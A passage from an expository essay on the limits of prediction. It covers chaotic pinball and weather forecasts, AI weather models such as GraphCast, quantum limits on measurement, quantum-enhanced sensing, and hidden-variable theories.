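The logarithm is the reason why every tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount to the forecast, about 2.3/λ. For a system whose errors double every day, λ is 0.69 per day, and the horizon looks like this:

| Initial error, as a fraction of Δ | Prediction horizon |
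|---|---|
| One tenth | 3.3 days |
| One thousandth | 10 days |
| One millionth | 20 days |
| One trillionth | 40 days |

Forecasters who can predict ten days ahead would have to measure everything a thousand times more precisely to predict twenty. Halving λ, the rate at which errors grow, would also double the horizon, but λ is a property of the system that intelligence can't change.

A chaotic system can still have a very long prediction horizon. The solar system is chaotic, but astronomers can easily predict where the planets will be next year. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar estimated that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every five million years. By the formula, an error of 15 metres in Earth's position today would take about 115 million years to grow as large as the distance from Earth to the Sun.

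Exponential separation is necessary for chaos but not sufficient. On a table with only two disks, two nearby pinballs would also separate, but according to ChaosBook they would never meet again. Chaos also needs mixing, which happens when the motion stays within a limited region, so that separated paths repeatedly fold back and come close to each other.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, describes a pinball game with three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the others. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces perfectly. The aim is to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

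Two balls travelling along parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart, hit the disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. If they hit it almost head-on, these directions differ by an angle of *d*/*R*, where *R* is the radius of the disk. Each ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles the difference, and the paths diverge at an angle of 2*d*/*R*. By the time the balls have crossed the distance *L* to the next disk, they are 2*L*/*R* × *d* apart, which is 5*d* on this table. Glancing hits spread the paths even more.

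The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the diameter of an atom, becomes at least 2.4 cm, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other may miss it entirely.

By the same arithmetic, someone who places the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Predicting eight would take a precision of about 50 nanometres, which Heninger allows a superintelligence might achieve with better cameras and more precise machining. Atomic-scale precision would extend the limit to 12 bounces.

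Heninger argues that nobody could predict further ahead, because Heisenberg's uncertainty relation prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the diameter of an atom. Quantum mechanics allows much greater precision for an object as heavy as a pinball, but this hardly affects his conclusion, since a millionfold improvement would add fewer than nine bounces to the prediction. A real table, with its slope, friction and bumpers, is harder to predict than this one.

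### Randomness, computing cost and uncomputability

Chaos is easy to confuse with other obstacles to prediction, but they have different remedies, and some have none.

Radioactive decay is random. In standard quantum mechanics, even a complete description of an unstable atom gives only the probability that it will decay in the next hour, so better measurement does not help. Better measurement always helps a little with a chaotic system, and perfect data would remove the limit on prediction. Randomness and chaos can look alike to an observer, and ChaosBook describes telling them apart as the main challenge in many practical settings, from stock markets to irregular heartbeats.

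Factoring a 2,048-bit number is hard only because it takes so much computation, since the number itself is known exactly. Tracing a pinball's path takes little computation. Heninger notes that a straightedge and compass are enough, and on a computer each further bounce requires only two or three more binary digits in the arithmetic. The path is hard to predict because the player doesn't know the ball's starting conditions precisely enough.

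The halting problem is uncomputable, so no computer can solve it in general, even with exact data and unlimited time. But a computer can calculate where a pinball will be after any given number of bounces, given its exact starting position and direction.

### Why the weather may have a fixed horizon

The horizon formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. The atmosphere contains low-pressure systems a thousand kilometres across, clouds within them, and small eddies within and below the clouds, and errors grow faster at the smaller scales. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discussed this in a 1972 talk that asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. According to *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024), Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three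 days, errors in clouds double faster, and errors in eddies faster still. Because the scales interact, an error in an eddy eventually becomes an error in the low-pressure system.

Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, illustrates the consequence with a series. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose observations are perfect and forecasts are good for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model represent smaller motions, but if errors in these motions grow twice as fast, this adds only three and a half days. Each further halving adds half as much as the one before.

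| Times the box width is halved | Horizon if each halving added 3.5 days | Horizon in Palmer's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 10.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 2 | 14 days | 12.3 days |
| 3 | 17.5 days | 13.1 days |
| 10 | 42 days | 13.99 days |
| Without end | Unlimited | 14 days |

In principle, a pinball player can predict the ball's path as far ahead as they like by making the initial error small enough, and the same is true of predictions in the three-equation model of chaos that Lorenz published in 1963. In his 1969 paper, *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz proposed a much stricter limit for some deterministic fluids, which cannot be predicted beyond a certain time however small the initial error is, unless it is exactly zero.

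Lorenz found that each scale of motion has a finite prediction horizon, provided energy does not fall off too rapidly towards small scales. If the smallest motions carry too little energy, their errors do not grow fast enough for the series to converge. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes Lorenz's theory as widely accepted but the model behind it as less so. Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for an energy distribution that critics consider unsuited to it.

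*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual two-week estimate to a 1966 report, which predates Lorenz's 1969 paper. In that report, Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days, and extrapolated from that rate. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the doubling time in newer models was mostly two to four days, and that errors stop growing once a forecast is no more accurate than a realistic weather map picked at random. In more recent simulations that represent storm clouds directly, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

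In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, published in June 2026, the meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig tested the idea of a fixed limit. They ran groups of forecasts with a conventional physics-based model and reduced the differences between the starting states step by step, down to a thousandth of today's uncertainty. The horizon at first grew steadily, as the formula predicts. Once the starting uncertainty fell below about 10% of its present level, each further reduction extended the horizon by less, and it levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error a user will tolerate, a threshold that Selz and Craig chose.

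Two weeks is also an average, since Palmer notes that the atmosphere is more predictable on some days than on others. Forecasting centres estimate how predictable it is by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and seeing how far they spread.

Palmer linked Lorenz's question to an open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 an AI system at OpenAI solved that problem, and a computer checked the proof in Lean. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid with finite energy that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, forms a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without bound in a finite time. Real fluids cannot move infinitely fast, so the equations no longer describe the fluid at such a singularity. Engineers interviewed in Kovac's *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough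 mean for real-world engineering?* (2026) expect little practical change, because the case is contrived and the equations were always an approximation. The proof doesn't settle whether Lorenz was right about a finite horizon, because it concerns a single flow with an exact starting state. Sensitivity to initial conditions is about how quickly two similar flows separate, which can happen while both remain smooth.

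### A forecast that worked for a month

Vonich and Hakim, of the University of Washington, challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. DeepMind trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours.

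Because GraphCast is a neural network, the method that trains it can also run in a different direction. Instead of adjusting the network's parameters, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the weather it started from:

1. They ran a two-day forecast from the ERA5 data for a given date.
2. They compared the forecast with the weather that followed and calculated how each number in the starting data had contributed to the error.
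3. They changed the starting data slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times.
4. They lengthened the forecast by three days and started again from the improved data.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, a year that was not in GraphCast's training data. Ten days ahead, the average error fell by 86%, and even the least successful case improved by 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the procedure to 32 days. These forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, a correlation of at least 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from normal. They showed some skill for 33 days.

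Vonich and Hakim argue that if the traditional view were right, no starting state should produce a skilful forecast so far ahead. They suggest that the rapid growth of small-scale errors may only weakly affect large weather patterns.

The obvious difficulty is that the procedure uses the weather it is supposed to predict. In GraphCast, small differences in the starting state double about once a day, so a tiny adjustment can steer a month-long forecast almost anywhere, including towards an outcome the researchers already know. They give several reasons to think the adjustments do more than steer the forecast to a known outcome. The starting data contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather sequence the forecast has to reproduce. Making ten times as many adjustments did not push the error below a certain level. The average adjustment also makes physical sense, because it strengthens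 the tropical circulation in a way that fits known faults in ERA5.

These are good reasons to think that the adjustments partly correct real errors in the starting data. But the adjusted data helped a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, much less, reducing its error after four days by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. This suggests that some of the adjustments compensate for faults in GraphCast itself. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers another interpretation, that the procedure favours large, slowly changing patterns, which are predictable for longer than the rest of the weather.

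Even if such starting states exist, nobody yet has a way to identify the best one in real time, according to Vonich and Hakim. For forecasts beyond 14 days, they had to switch from the standard 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, to 64-bit arithmetic, because the adjustments to the starting state had become too small for 32-bit. No network of weather instruments comes near that precision. By the horizon formula, if errors double every day, forecasting 20 days further ahead requires starting data about a million times more accurate.

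### AI models and small-scale errors

A more basic objection is that AI weather models may be more predictable than the weather. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that tiny initial differences grew only slowly in Pangu-Weather, and that the model showed no sign of a fixed limit on prediction. If GraphCast has the same fault, its month-long forecasts are weaker evidence of how predictable the atmosphere is.

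Selz and Craig tested six AI models, including GraphCast, in a 2026 study. In their most detailed physics-based simulation, the energy of the error grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Some of the AI models showed no rapid growth, so their prediction horizon kept getting longer as the initial error shrank. Others, including GraphCast, showed rapid growth, but it came mainly from rounding errors on graphics chips and had no connection with rain. When two of these models ran on ordinary processors, the rapid growth disappeared. Selz and Craig conclude that physics-based models are a more reliable guide to the limits of prediction, and they cite Vonich and Hakim for the opposite view.

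Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts and report that these also fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. At a scale of about 400 km, however, three of the four started with errors that were already as large as they could get. Only NeuralGCM started with errors small enough to show whether they would grow quickly, and they did not.

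Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the fault to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on an artificial system with 8 slow variables for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small motions such as clouds. An AI model trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, had a Lyapunov exponent for those variables about eight times smaller than the true one. Its forecasts of the slow variables were also about seven times more accurate than those of a model trained on everything.

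The same trade-off appears in Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions for different time steps. The version with a 24-hour step made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with a one-hour step had something like the missing error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the coarser models learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without inheriting the small motions' rapidly growing errors.

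Neural networks can be trained to predict the weather backwards in time. A network that learned to work out yesterday's weather from today's was accurate for 6.5 days into the past, while a matching network trained to forecast was accurate for 9.1 days into the future. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost immediately, because friction and heat flow smooth out differences when time runs forwards and amplify errors when it runs in reverse.

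Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that disagreement with a physics-based model does not prove an AI model wrong, since physics-based models also have faults. Their results still weaken conclusions about the atmosphere drawn from GraphCast, because a model with a smaller Lyapunov exponent than the real system makes that system look predictable for longer than it is. The results do not fully explain Vonich and Hakim's finding, which came from comparing forecasts with the weather that occurred. An accurate month-long forecast from starting data chosen without knowledge of the outcome would be much stronger evidence that the atmosphere is predictable that far ahead.

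For everyday forecasting, the dispute matters little so far. Selz and Craig note that the errors in today's starting data are too large for the butterfly effect to be the main obstacle, and AI models handle errors of that size realistically. Forecasts within the two-week limit can still improve, and AI is improving them. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The meteorologist Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, by early September, the model's five-day forecasts of that season's storm paths had been up to 30% more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones. AI models are weaker on extremes without precedent in their training data, which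 Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect may also result from the missing small-scale motions.

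## How precisely the world can be measured

A forecast of a chaotic system reaches only as far as the precision of its starting data allows. Engineers can build better instruments, but quantum mechanics limits all of them. Popular accounts refer to these limits as Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a name that covers three separate claims:

- No particle has both an exact position and an exact momentum.
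- Measuring one property of a particle disturbs another.
- Nobody can determine the complete state of a single unknown particle.

### Position and momentum have no exact joint values

Momentum is mass times velocity. If an experimenter prepares many particles in the same state, measurements of position have some standard deviation Δx and measurements of momentum have some standard deviation Δp. For every quantum state,

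Δx·Δp ≥ ħ/2.

According to *Physical content of Heisenberg's uncertainty relation*, Werner Heisenberg proved the uncertainty relation for states whose positions follow a bell curve, and Earle Kennard proved it in general.

The relation holds even with perfect instruments. If an experimenter measured position on half of the particles and momentum on the other half, so that no particle was measured twice, the two spreads would still satisfy it.

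The practical effect of the uncertainty principle depends on mass. If an object's position is uncertain by 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the size of an atom, its speed is uncertain by at least 580 kilometres a second for an electron, but only 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres a second for an 80-gram steel pinball. At that speed, the ball would move about three thousandths of a millimetre in the present age of the universe.

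### Measurement disturbance

In 1927 Heisenberg imagined locating an electron with a microscope. Light cannot locate an object much more precisely than the light's wavelength, and light of shorter wavelength carries more momentum, so measuring the electron's position more precisely disturbs its momentum more. He concluded that the error ε of the position measurement times the disturbance η of the momentum is about as large as Planck's constant.

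This does not follow from the relation between Δx and Δp, as the physicist Masanao Ozawa showed in *Universally valid reformulation of the Heisenberg uncertainty principle on noise and disturbance*. Defining ε and η as root-mean-square averages, he derived a longer inequality:

εη + εΔp + Δxη ≥ ħ/2.

The two additional terms in Ozawa's inequality allow Heisenberg's product εη to be smaller than ħ/2. Ozawa's *Disproving Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation* (2013) describes models of position measurements with zero error and a finite disturbance. In 2012, experimenters tested the corresponding relations for neutron spins in Vienna and polarised photons in Toronto, and their results agreed with his inequality.

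Busch, Lahti and Werner defend Heisenberg's relation in *Proof of Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation* (2013), using different definitions from Ozawa's. They treat error and disturbance as properties of the instrument, judged by its worst performance over many states, whereas Ozawa's values also depend on the particular state. In *Comment on "Experimental Test of Error-Disturbance Uncertainty Relations by Weak Measurement"* (2014), they argue that Ozawa's results do not refute the general idea of a trade-off between error and disturbance.

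The argument continues in *Proof of Heisenberg's Error-Disturbance Relation for Individual Measurements* (2026), which proposes that Heisenberg meant the uncertainty left in the electron's position just after the measurement, and that his relation always holds under this reading.

A forecaster doesn't need to wait for the dispute to be settled, because a forecast starts from the state after the measurement, and both sides agree that this state satisfies Δx·Δp ≥ ħ/2.

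### One unknown state

As with a qubit, nobody can work out the unknown state of a single particle by measuring it, or copy the state to make more measurements. Someone who prepared the particle can know its state completely, but its position and momentum remain uncertain because a spread of possible values is part of the state.

Measuring many particles in the same unknown state can reveal that state, but it does not reduce Δx or Δp for any of them. A weather forecaster has no such copies to measure, because each day's atmosphere occurs only once.

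### Twenty-two bounces of a pinball

Heninger assumed that nobody could locate a pinball more precisely than the diameter of an atom, and calculated that 12 bounces would be predictable. For a ball as heavy as 80 grams, the quantum limit is much smaller than an atom's diameter.

Suppose the ball takes 0.1 seconds to cross the 5 cm between disks. A player who fixes its position to within Δx leaves its sideways speed uncertain by at least ħ/(2*m*Δx), where *m* is its mass. This speed error becomes a position error during the flight:

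| Initial position error | Further error after 0.1 seconds, at least |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ m | 7 × 10⁻²⁵ m |
| 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ m | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ m |
| 10⁻²⁰ m | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ m |
| 10⁻²⁵ m | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |

Beyond a certain point, placing the ball more precisely makes the forecast worse. In the last row, the speed error moves the ball by several atomic diameters before it reaches the next disk. The best compromise makes the two errors equal, and together they come to

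√(ħ*t*/*m*) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ m,

where *t* is the time between bounces. Beckey, Carney and Marocco (2023), in *Quantum measurements in fundamental physics*, derive this formula, known as the standard quantum limit, for a mirror that an experimenter measures twice.

If the error grows fivefold with each bounce, it reaches about 2.7 cm after 22 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Knowing the starting position about ten million times more precisely, to the quantum limit instead of the size of an atom, therefore makes only ten more bounces predictable.

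The calculation assumes that the player knows the shape and position of every disk exactly, that nothing but the disks affects the ball, and that the starting errors in its position and speed are independent.

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, did a similar calculation for other colliding objects, asking how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty decides which object is hit next:

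| System | Initial quantum uncertainty | Growth per collision | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ m | 5 times | 25 |
| Billiard balls | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m | 70 times | 8 |
| Air molecules | 3 × 10⁻⁹ m | Over 4,000 times | Less than 1 |

Billiard balls become unpredictable sooner than the pinball mainly because they travel a metre between collisions in this model, so small differences in direction grow more before the next collision. For air, the initial uncertainty is larger than a molecule. Albrecht and Phillips conclude that the randomness of everyday events, including coin tosses, ultimately comes from quantum mechanics.

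At room temperature, air molecules strike the ball unevenly and push it off course by very roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres between bounces. That error is about 4,000 times the quantum limit and shortens the pinball forecast from 22 bounces to about 17. Heat also makes the disks and table vibrate. An engineer could reduce both effects by pumping out the air and cooling the table, but the quantum limit would remain.

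Heninger also considers the ball as a quantum object. Its wave packet, the region where its amplitude is significant, follows the ordinary path at first and widens as fast as the ordinary error grows. Eventually it covers the whole table. The calculation then gives the probability of finding the ball in each place, but not where it will be.

### Getting more from each photon

Most precise measurements combine many weak signals. In an interferometer, for example, a photon's chance of reaching a given detector depends on the phase difference between the two paths. One photon gives little information about that difference, but with *N* independent photons the error in the estimate is proportional to 1/√*N*, so 10,000 photons give a hundredth of the error of one. The error of an opinion poll shrinks in the same way as the pollster asks more people.

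Entangled photons can reduce the error further. If *N* photons are in a superposition of all taking one path and all taking the other, their phase shifts add up. The total shift is *N* times as large, and the error falls in proportion to 1/*N*, which physicists call the Heisenberg limit. With 10,000 photons, this makes the error another hundred times smaller. But if a single photon escapes, it carries information about which path the photons took, and the interference disappears.

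LIGO, a pair of observatories in the United States that detect gravitational waves, uses a more robust method. Each observatory reflects laser light between mirrors to compare the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms. The formula used for the pinball gives a standard quantum limit of around 10⁻¹⁹ metres for a 40-kilogram mirror and a signal of about 100 cycles a second, as Beckey and colleagues calculate.

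The light has two kinds of quantum noise. Random variations in its phase blur the measurement, mostly at high frequencies, and random variations in its amplitude push the mirrors around, mostly at low frequencies. The spreads of these two variations obey their own uncertainty relation, so squeezed light has less noise of one kind and more of the other.

LIGO needs low phase noise at high frequencies and low amplitude noise at low frequencies, so it sends squeezed light through a 300-metre cavity that makes the light reduce the right kind of noise at each frequency (*Optical Spring Tracking for Enhancing Quantum-Limited Interferometers*, 2024).

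*Simultaneous Misalignment and Mode Mismatch Sensing in Optical Cavities Using Intensity-Only Measurements* (2026) reports that squeezing raised the rate of gravitational-wave detections by up to 65%. In 2024, LIGO scientists reported in *Science* that squeezing had brought quantum noise below the standard quantum limit.

Losing light limits the benefit of squeezing, because ordinary quantum noise replaces the lost light. Squeezing of 10 decibels reduces the noise power to a tenth of its normal level, but if 20% of the light is lost, the noise power is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2, or 28% of normal. Even perfect squeezing would leave 20%. According to *LIGO Detector Characterization* (2026), the Hanford observatory achieved at least 4.5 decibels of squeezing for 27% of its observing time in the last part of its latest run. That much squeezing leaves at most about 35% of the noise power.

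Squeezing also helps only where quantum noise is the main problem. *Fundamental Limits of Quantum Sensors for Gravitational Wave Detection* (2026) finds that it would do little for LISA, a planned detector in space, because other noise dominates. Beckey and colleagues note that an enormous amount of ordinary engineering has to come first, and that a larger conventional instrument is sometimes the better choice.

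### Choosing what to disturb

An experimenter can also choose a measurement that disturbs something that does not matter. Measuring a freely moving object's momentum disturbs its position, but its momentum stays the same as it moves, so a second measurement gives the same result. Measuring its position disturbs its momentum, which changes where it will be later. A measurement that leaves the quantity of interest intact is called a quantum non-demolition measurement. Some proposed gravitational-wave detectors would use this idea to track the speed of their mirrors instead of their positions.

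A similar technique could, in principle, extend the pinball forecast. Each bounce magnifies one combination of the ball's position and velocity and shrinks another. An ideal measurement would determine the magnified combination extremely precisely and disturb only the one that shrinks. The starting errors in position and velocity would then be correlated, whereas the 22-bounce calculation assumes they are independent.

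However, the disturbance must be smaller than the table, or the forecast would have no usable starting point. Under the uncertainty relation, this method could extend the forecast horizon to roughly 44 bounces at most, about double what it was. Nobody knows how to make such a measurement on a steel ball.

### Learning with a quantum memory

For some tasks, quantum technology offers a much larger saving than a square root. *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of studying an unknown state of *n* qubits when an experiment can produce many copies of it. The conventional way is to measure each copy as it arrives and analyse the results on an ordinary computer. The other is to store copies in a quantum memory and measure them together.

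In their main test, a hidden rule assigned each qubit one of three measurements, X, Y or Z, or left the qubit out. Like position and momentum, X, Y and Z can't have exact values at the same time. If someone measured a copy according to the hidden rule and multiplied the results, counting each as +1 or −1, the product would have the same sign 97.5% of the time. If they followed any other rule, the sign would be random. After the learner had finished measuring, the researchers announced two rules, and the learner had to say which was the real one.

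A conventional experimenter who picks X, Y or Z at random for each qubit rarely picks the right combination. With 20 qubits and a rule that involves all of them, the chance of picking it is about one in 3.5 billion per copy. Better measurements help, but the team proved that any method that measures the copies one at a time needs on the order of 2ⁿ copies for n qubits, or about a million for 20.

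With two copies in memory, the learner can measure each qubit in one copy jointly with its partner in the other. This can reveal whether the partners agree in X, in Y and in Z, although no measurement reveals all three values for a single qubit. Each pair of copies therefore tests every possible rule at once. The product of a rule's comparisons is +1 about 95% of the time if the rule is the real one, and half of the time if it is wrong. Without noise, a small number of pairs is enough to identify the real rule, however many qubits the state has.

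Huang and colleagues tested this on Google's Sycamore chip, using up to 40 qubits to hold two copies of a 20-qubit state. A neural network trained on simulations of fewer than eight qubits interpreted the noisy results. The conventional experiments did not reach 70% accuracy using up to 5,000 copies for states of 10 or more qubits. *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform* (Liu, Brunel and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving in the Sycamore experiment at a factor of about 100,000.

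The theorem holds even if the conventional experimenter has unlimited ordinary computing power, so a superintelligence without a quantum memory would need as many copies as any other experimenter without one. If the memory is too small, the number of copies needed becomes exponential again, but *Exponential separations between learning with and without quantum memory* (2021) concludes that a quantum computer with fewer than a hundred qubits could already help experimenters.

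Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to light. They studied a process that randomly shifts the amplitude and phase of a series of 100 light pulses, and aimed to learn the pattern of the shifts. For each pulse they prepared a pair of entangled beams, sent one through the process and kept the other as a reference.

Nobody can measure both components of a single beam exactly at the same time, but the difference between two beams in one component and their sum in the other can both have exact values at once. With perfect entanglement, researchers could measure both parts of the shift without adding any noise.

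Their entanglement was far from perfect, at about 5 decibels of squeezing, yet they needed only about 10⁷ samples. They estimated, by extrapolating from smaller cases, that a standard method without entanglement would need 7 × 10¹⁸. At their rate of a million pulses a second, their method takes about a quarter of an hour, and the standard one would take more than 20 million years.

This comparison depends on the extrapolation and on one particular conventional method. In a separate test with 120 pulses, Liu and colleagues compared their results with a proven limit on all methods without entanglement. The task was to decide which of two families a process belonged to. They were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They collected the data in 12 seconds, while any method without entanglement would have needed more than 600 years to do as well.

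In both experiments the researchers created the unknown state or process themselves. To study something in nature this way, they would need to transfer its quantum state into a memory without destroying that state, and Huang and colleagues write that suitable sensors do not yet exist.

### Sensors that run quantum algorithms

In *Quantum Computing Enhanced Sensing*, Allen, Machado and colleagues (2025) propose connecting a sensor directly to a quantum computer to detect a weak oscillating signal of unknown frequency, of the kind some theories of dark matter predict. The usual method divides the possible frequencies into narrow bands and checks each in turn. Allen and colleagues instead search the bands with Grover's algorithm. With 10,000 bands, this reduces the sensing time from 10,000 units to on the order of 100, apart from some slowly growing factors. They also prove that no method allowed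 by quantum mechanics can do substantially better, however many qubits it uses for the computation.

Two groups demonstrated the idea in September 2026 with a superconducting qubit coupled to a microwave cavity. The number of photons in the cavity determines which frequency affects the qubit. An arriving signal flips the sign of the amplitude for the matching number of photons, as a query in Grover's algorithm does.

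In *Experimental realization of quantum-computing-enhanced sensing* (2026), Xu, Huang and colleagues at Tsinghua University distinguished 11 possible frequencies after letting the signal act twice. Checking the frequencies one by one would have distinguished three. In *Experimental quantum-computing-enhanced sensing using Grover's algorithm* (2026), Ouellet, Sen and colleagues at Cornell University tested whether a signal fell within a given range of frequencies. When the range was wider than about 10 MHz, their method needed less signal than the ordinary one, in some cases less than a tenth as much. The ordinary method was better for narrower ranges.

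Grover's algorithm has no such early success in computing, because slow quantum gates cancel out its advantage. Ouellet and colleagues explain that slow gates matter much less in sensing, where the scarce resource is the signal.

### What better sensors add to a forecast

A superintelligence could use these gains to find new particles, characterise materials or detect fainter astronomical events. They help much less in forecasting chaotic systems, because the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the starting data. For a pinball, the quantum limit is about nine trillion times more precise than a measurement to a tenth of a millimetre, but reaching it would extend the forecast by fewer than 19 bounces.

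The exponential advantage of quantum memories applies to learning the properties of a state or process that can be repeated many times. This could improve the equations in a forecasting model, but it does not supply the starting state of tomorrow's weather.

### Whether quantum randomness hides a readable pattern

These limits all assume that quantum mechanics fully describes what anyone can know. An article in The Conversation raises the possibility that the universe is deterministic in a way people cannot grasp, and that a super-advanced intelligence might discover the hidden variables that fix the outcomes of quantum measurements.

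In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that an important class of hidden-variable theories contradicts quantum mechanics. The CHSH game, which entangled players win 85% of the time instead of 75%, is based on a version of his argument that John Clauser and three colleagues published in 1969. Hidden variables that fix every result in advance correspond to players who agree on their answers beforehand. Experimenters usually report a score *S*, which is eight times the chance of winning minus four. Such hidden variables allow a score of at most 2, and quantum mechanics allows up to 2√2, or about 2.83.

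The proof assumes that measuring one particle does not affect the other, and that the choice of measurements is independent of the hidden variables. Experimenters have worked to make both assumptions hard to deny. In 1982 Alain Aspect's group in Paris switched the measurement settings while the photons were in flight. In 2015 a team in Delft entangled electrons 1.3 kilometres apart and completed both measurements before light could travel between them. They counted every trial so missing data could not bias the result. Their score was 2.42 ± 0.20 in 245 trials. Groups in Vienna and Boulder, Colorado, obtained much stronger statistical evidence the same year.

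A deterministic theory can still agree with these results if it rejects one of Bell's assumptions. Some physicists question the assumption that the choice of measurements is independent of the hidden variables. In 2018 a team used the colours of light from distant quasars to choose the measurement settings, so any common cause would have had to act more than seven billion years ago.

In IAI's *Chaos theory eliminates quantum uncertainty*, the climate physicist Palmer argues that quantum uncertainty is a form of deterministic chaos. Even if he is right, a superintelligence could not predict quantum events without extremely precise data about the hidden state that determines them.

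Bohmian mechanics instead gives up the assumption that distant particles do not affect each other. In this theory, every particle always has an exact position, and the wave function of ordinary quantum mechanics guides its motion. Identical experiments turn out differently because the particles start in slightly different places.

*Bohmian Mechanics as the Foundation of Quantum Mechanics* explains that the theory makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics if the particles' starting positions are random, with probabilities given by the squared magnitude of the wave function. Physicists call this condition quantum equilibrium.

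In *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*, Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì argue that nobody inside a Bohmian universe could then know a particle's position more precisely than its wave allows. An observer can learn about a particle only by interacting with it, and an interaction that gives a more precise position also narrows the wave that guides the particle from then on. A narrower wave spreads faster, as the pinball calculation showed. A superintelligence in a Bohmian universe would therefore face the same limit of 22 bounces, even though the ball would be following an exact path.

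In *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* (2010), Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner argued more generally that if experimenters can choose their measurements freely, no additional information could improve on the predictions of quantum mechanics.

Ghirardi and Romano (2013), in *About possible extensions of quantum theory*, object that this definition of free choice includes more than freedom, and would make Bohmian mechanics incompatible with free will. Lin (2025), in *On possible extensions of quantum mechanics*, disagrees with their criticism but argues that the proof has another gap, because it works only when quantum mechanics predicts an outcome with certainty or gives no information about it at all. If so, the theorem does not rule out a theory that predicts better than quantum mechanics in the cases in between.

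Antony Valentini, who also works on Bohm's theory, thinks the uncertainty principle holds because of the state matter is in now. In *Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule* (2019), he compares this state, called quantum equilibrium, to a gas that has settled to an even temperature, and argues that particles outside equilibrium would violate the principle. Someone with these particles could measure ordinary ones more precisely than quantum mechanics allows, and could send signals faster than light. Valentini has suggested looking for such particles among relics of the very early universe, but nobody has found any.

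## Whether a quantum computer could predict a chaotic system further ahead

As instruments improve, forecasts of a chaotic system lengthen only slowly, and quantum mechanics limits how precise the instruments can become. Forecasting also requires calculating how the system will evolve from its measured starting state, and a faster computer can help with that.

An error made early in the calculation grows in the same way as an error in the starting data, so the two add up. A perfect calculation would remove the first and leave the second. By the horizon formula, if errors double every day, it would lengthen the forecast by these amounts:

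| Error from the calculation | Gain from a perfect calculation |
|---|---|
| Ten times the measurement error | 3.5 days |
| Equal to the measurement error | 1 day |
| A tenth of the measurement error | 3.3 hours |
| A hundredth of the measurement error | 21 minutes |

How much a quantum computer could help therefore depends on the size of the errors in ordinary calculations, which differ greatly between a pinball table and the atmosphere.

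### A thousand bounces on a laptop

Errors on Heninger's table grow about fivefold with each bounce, so each further bounce requires about 0.7 more decimal digits of precision, and 1,000 bounces require about 700. If a programmer chooses the ball's starting position and direction, the program has exact values for both. A laptop can then calculate all 1,000 bounces in under a second, because each bounce takes only a few dozen operations on 700-digit numbers.

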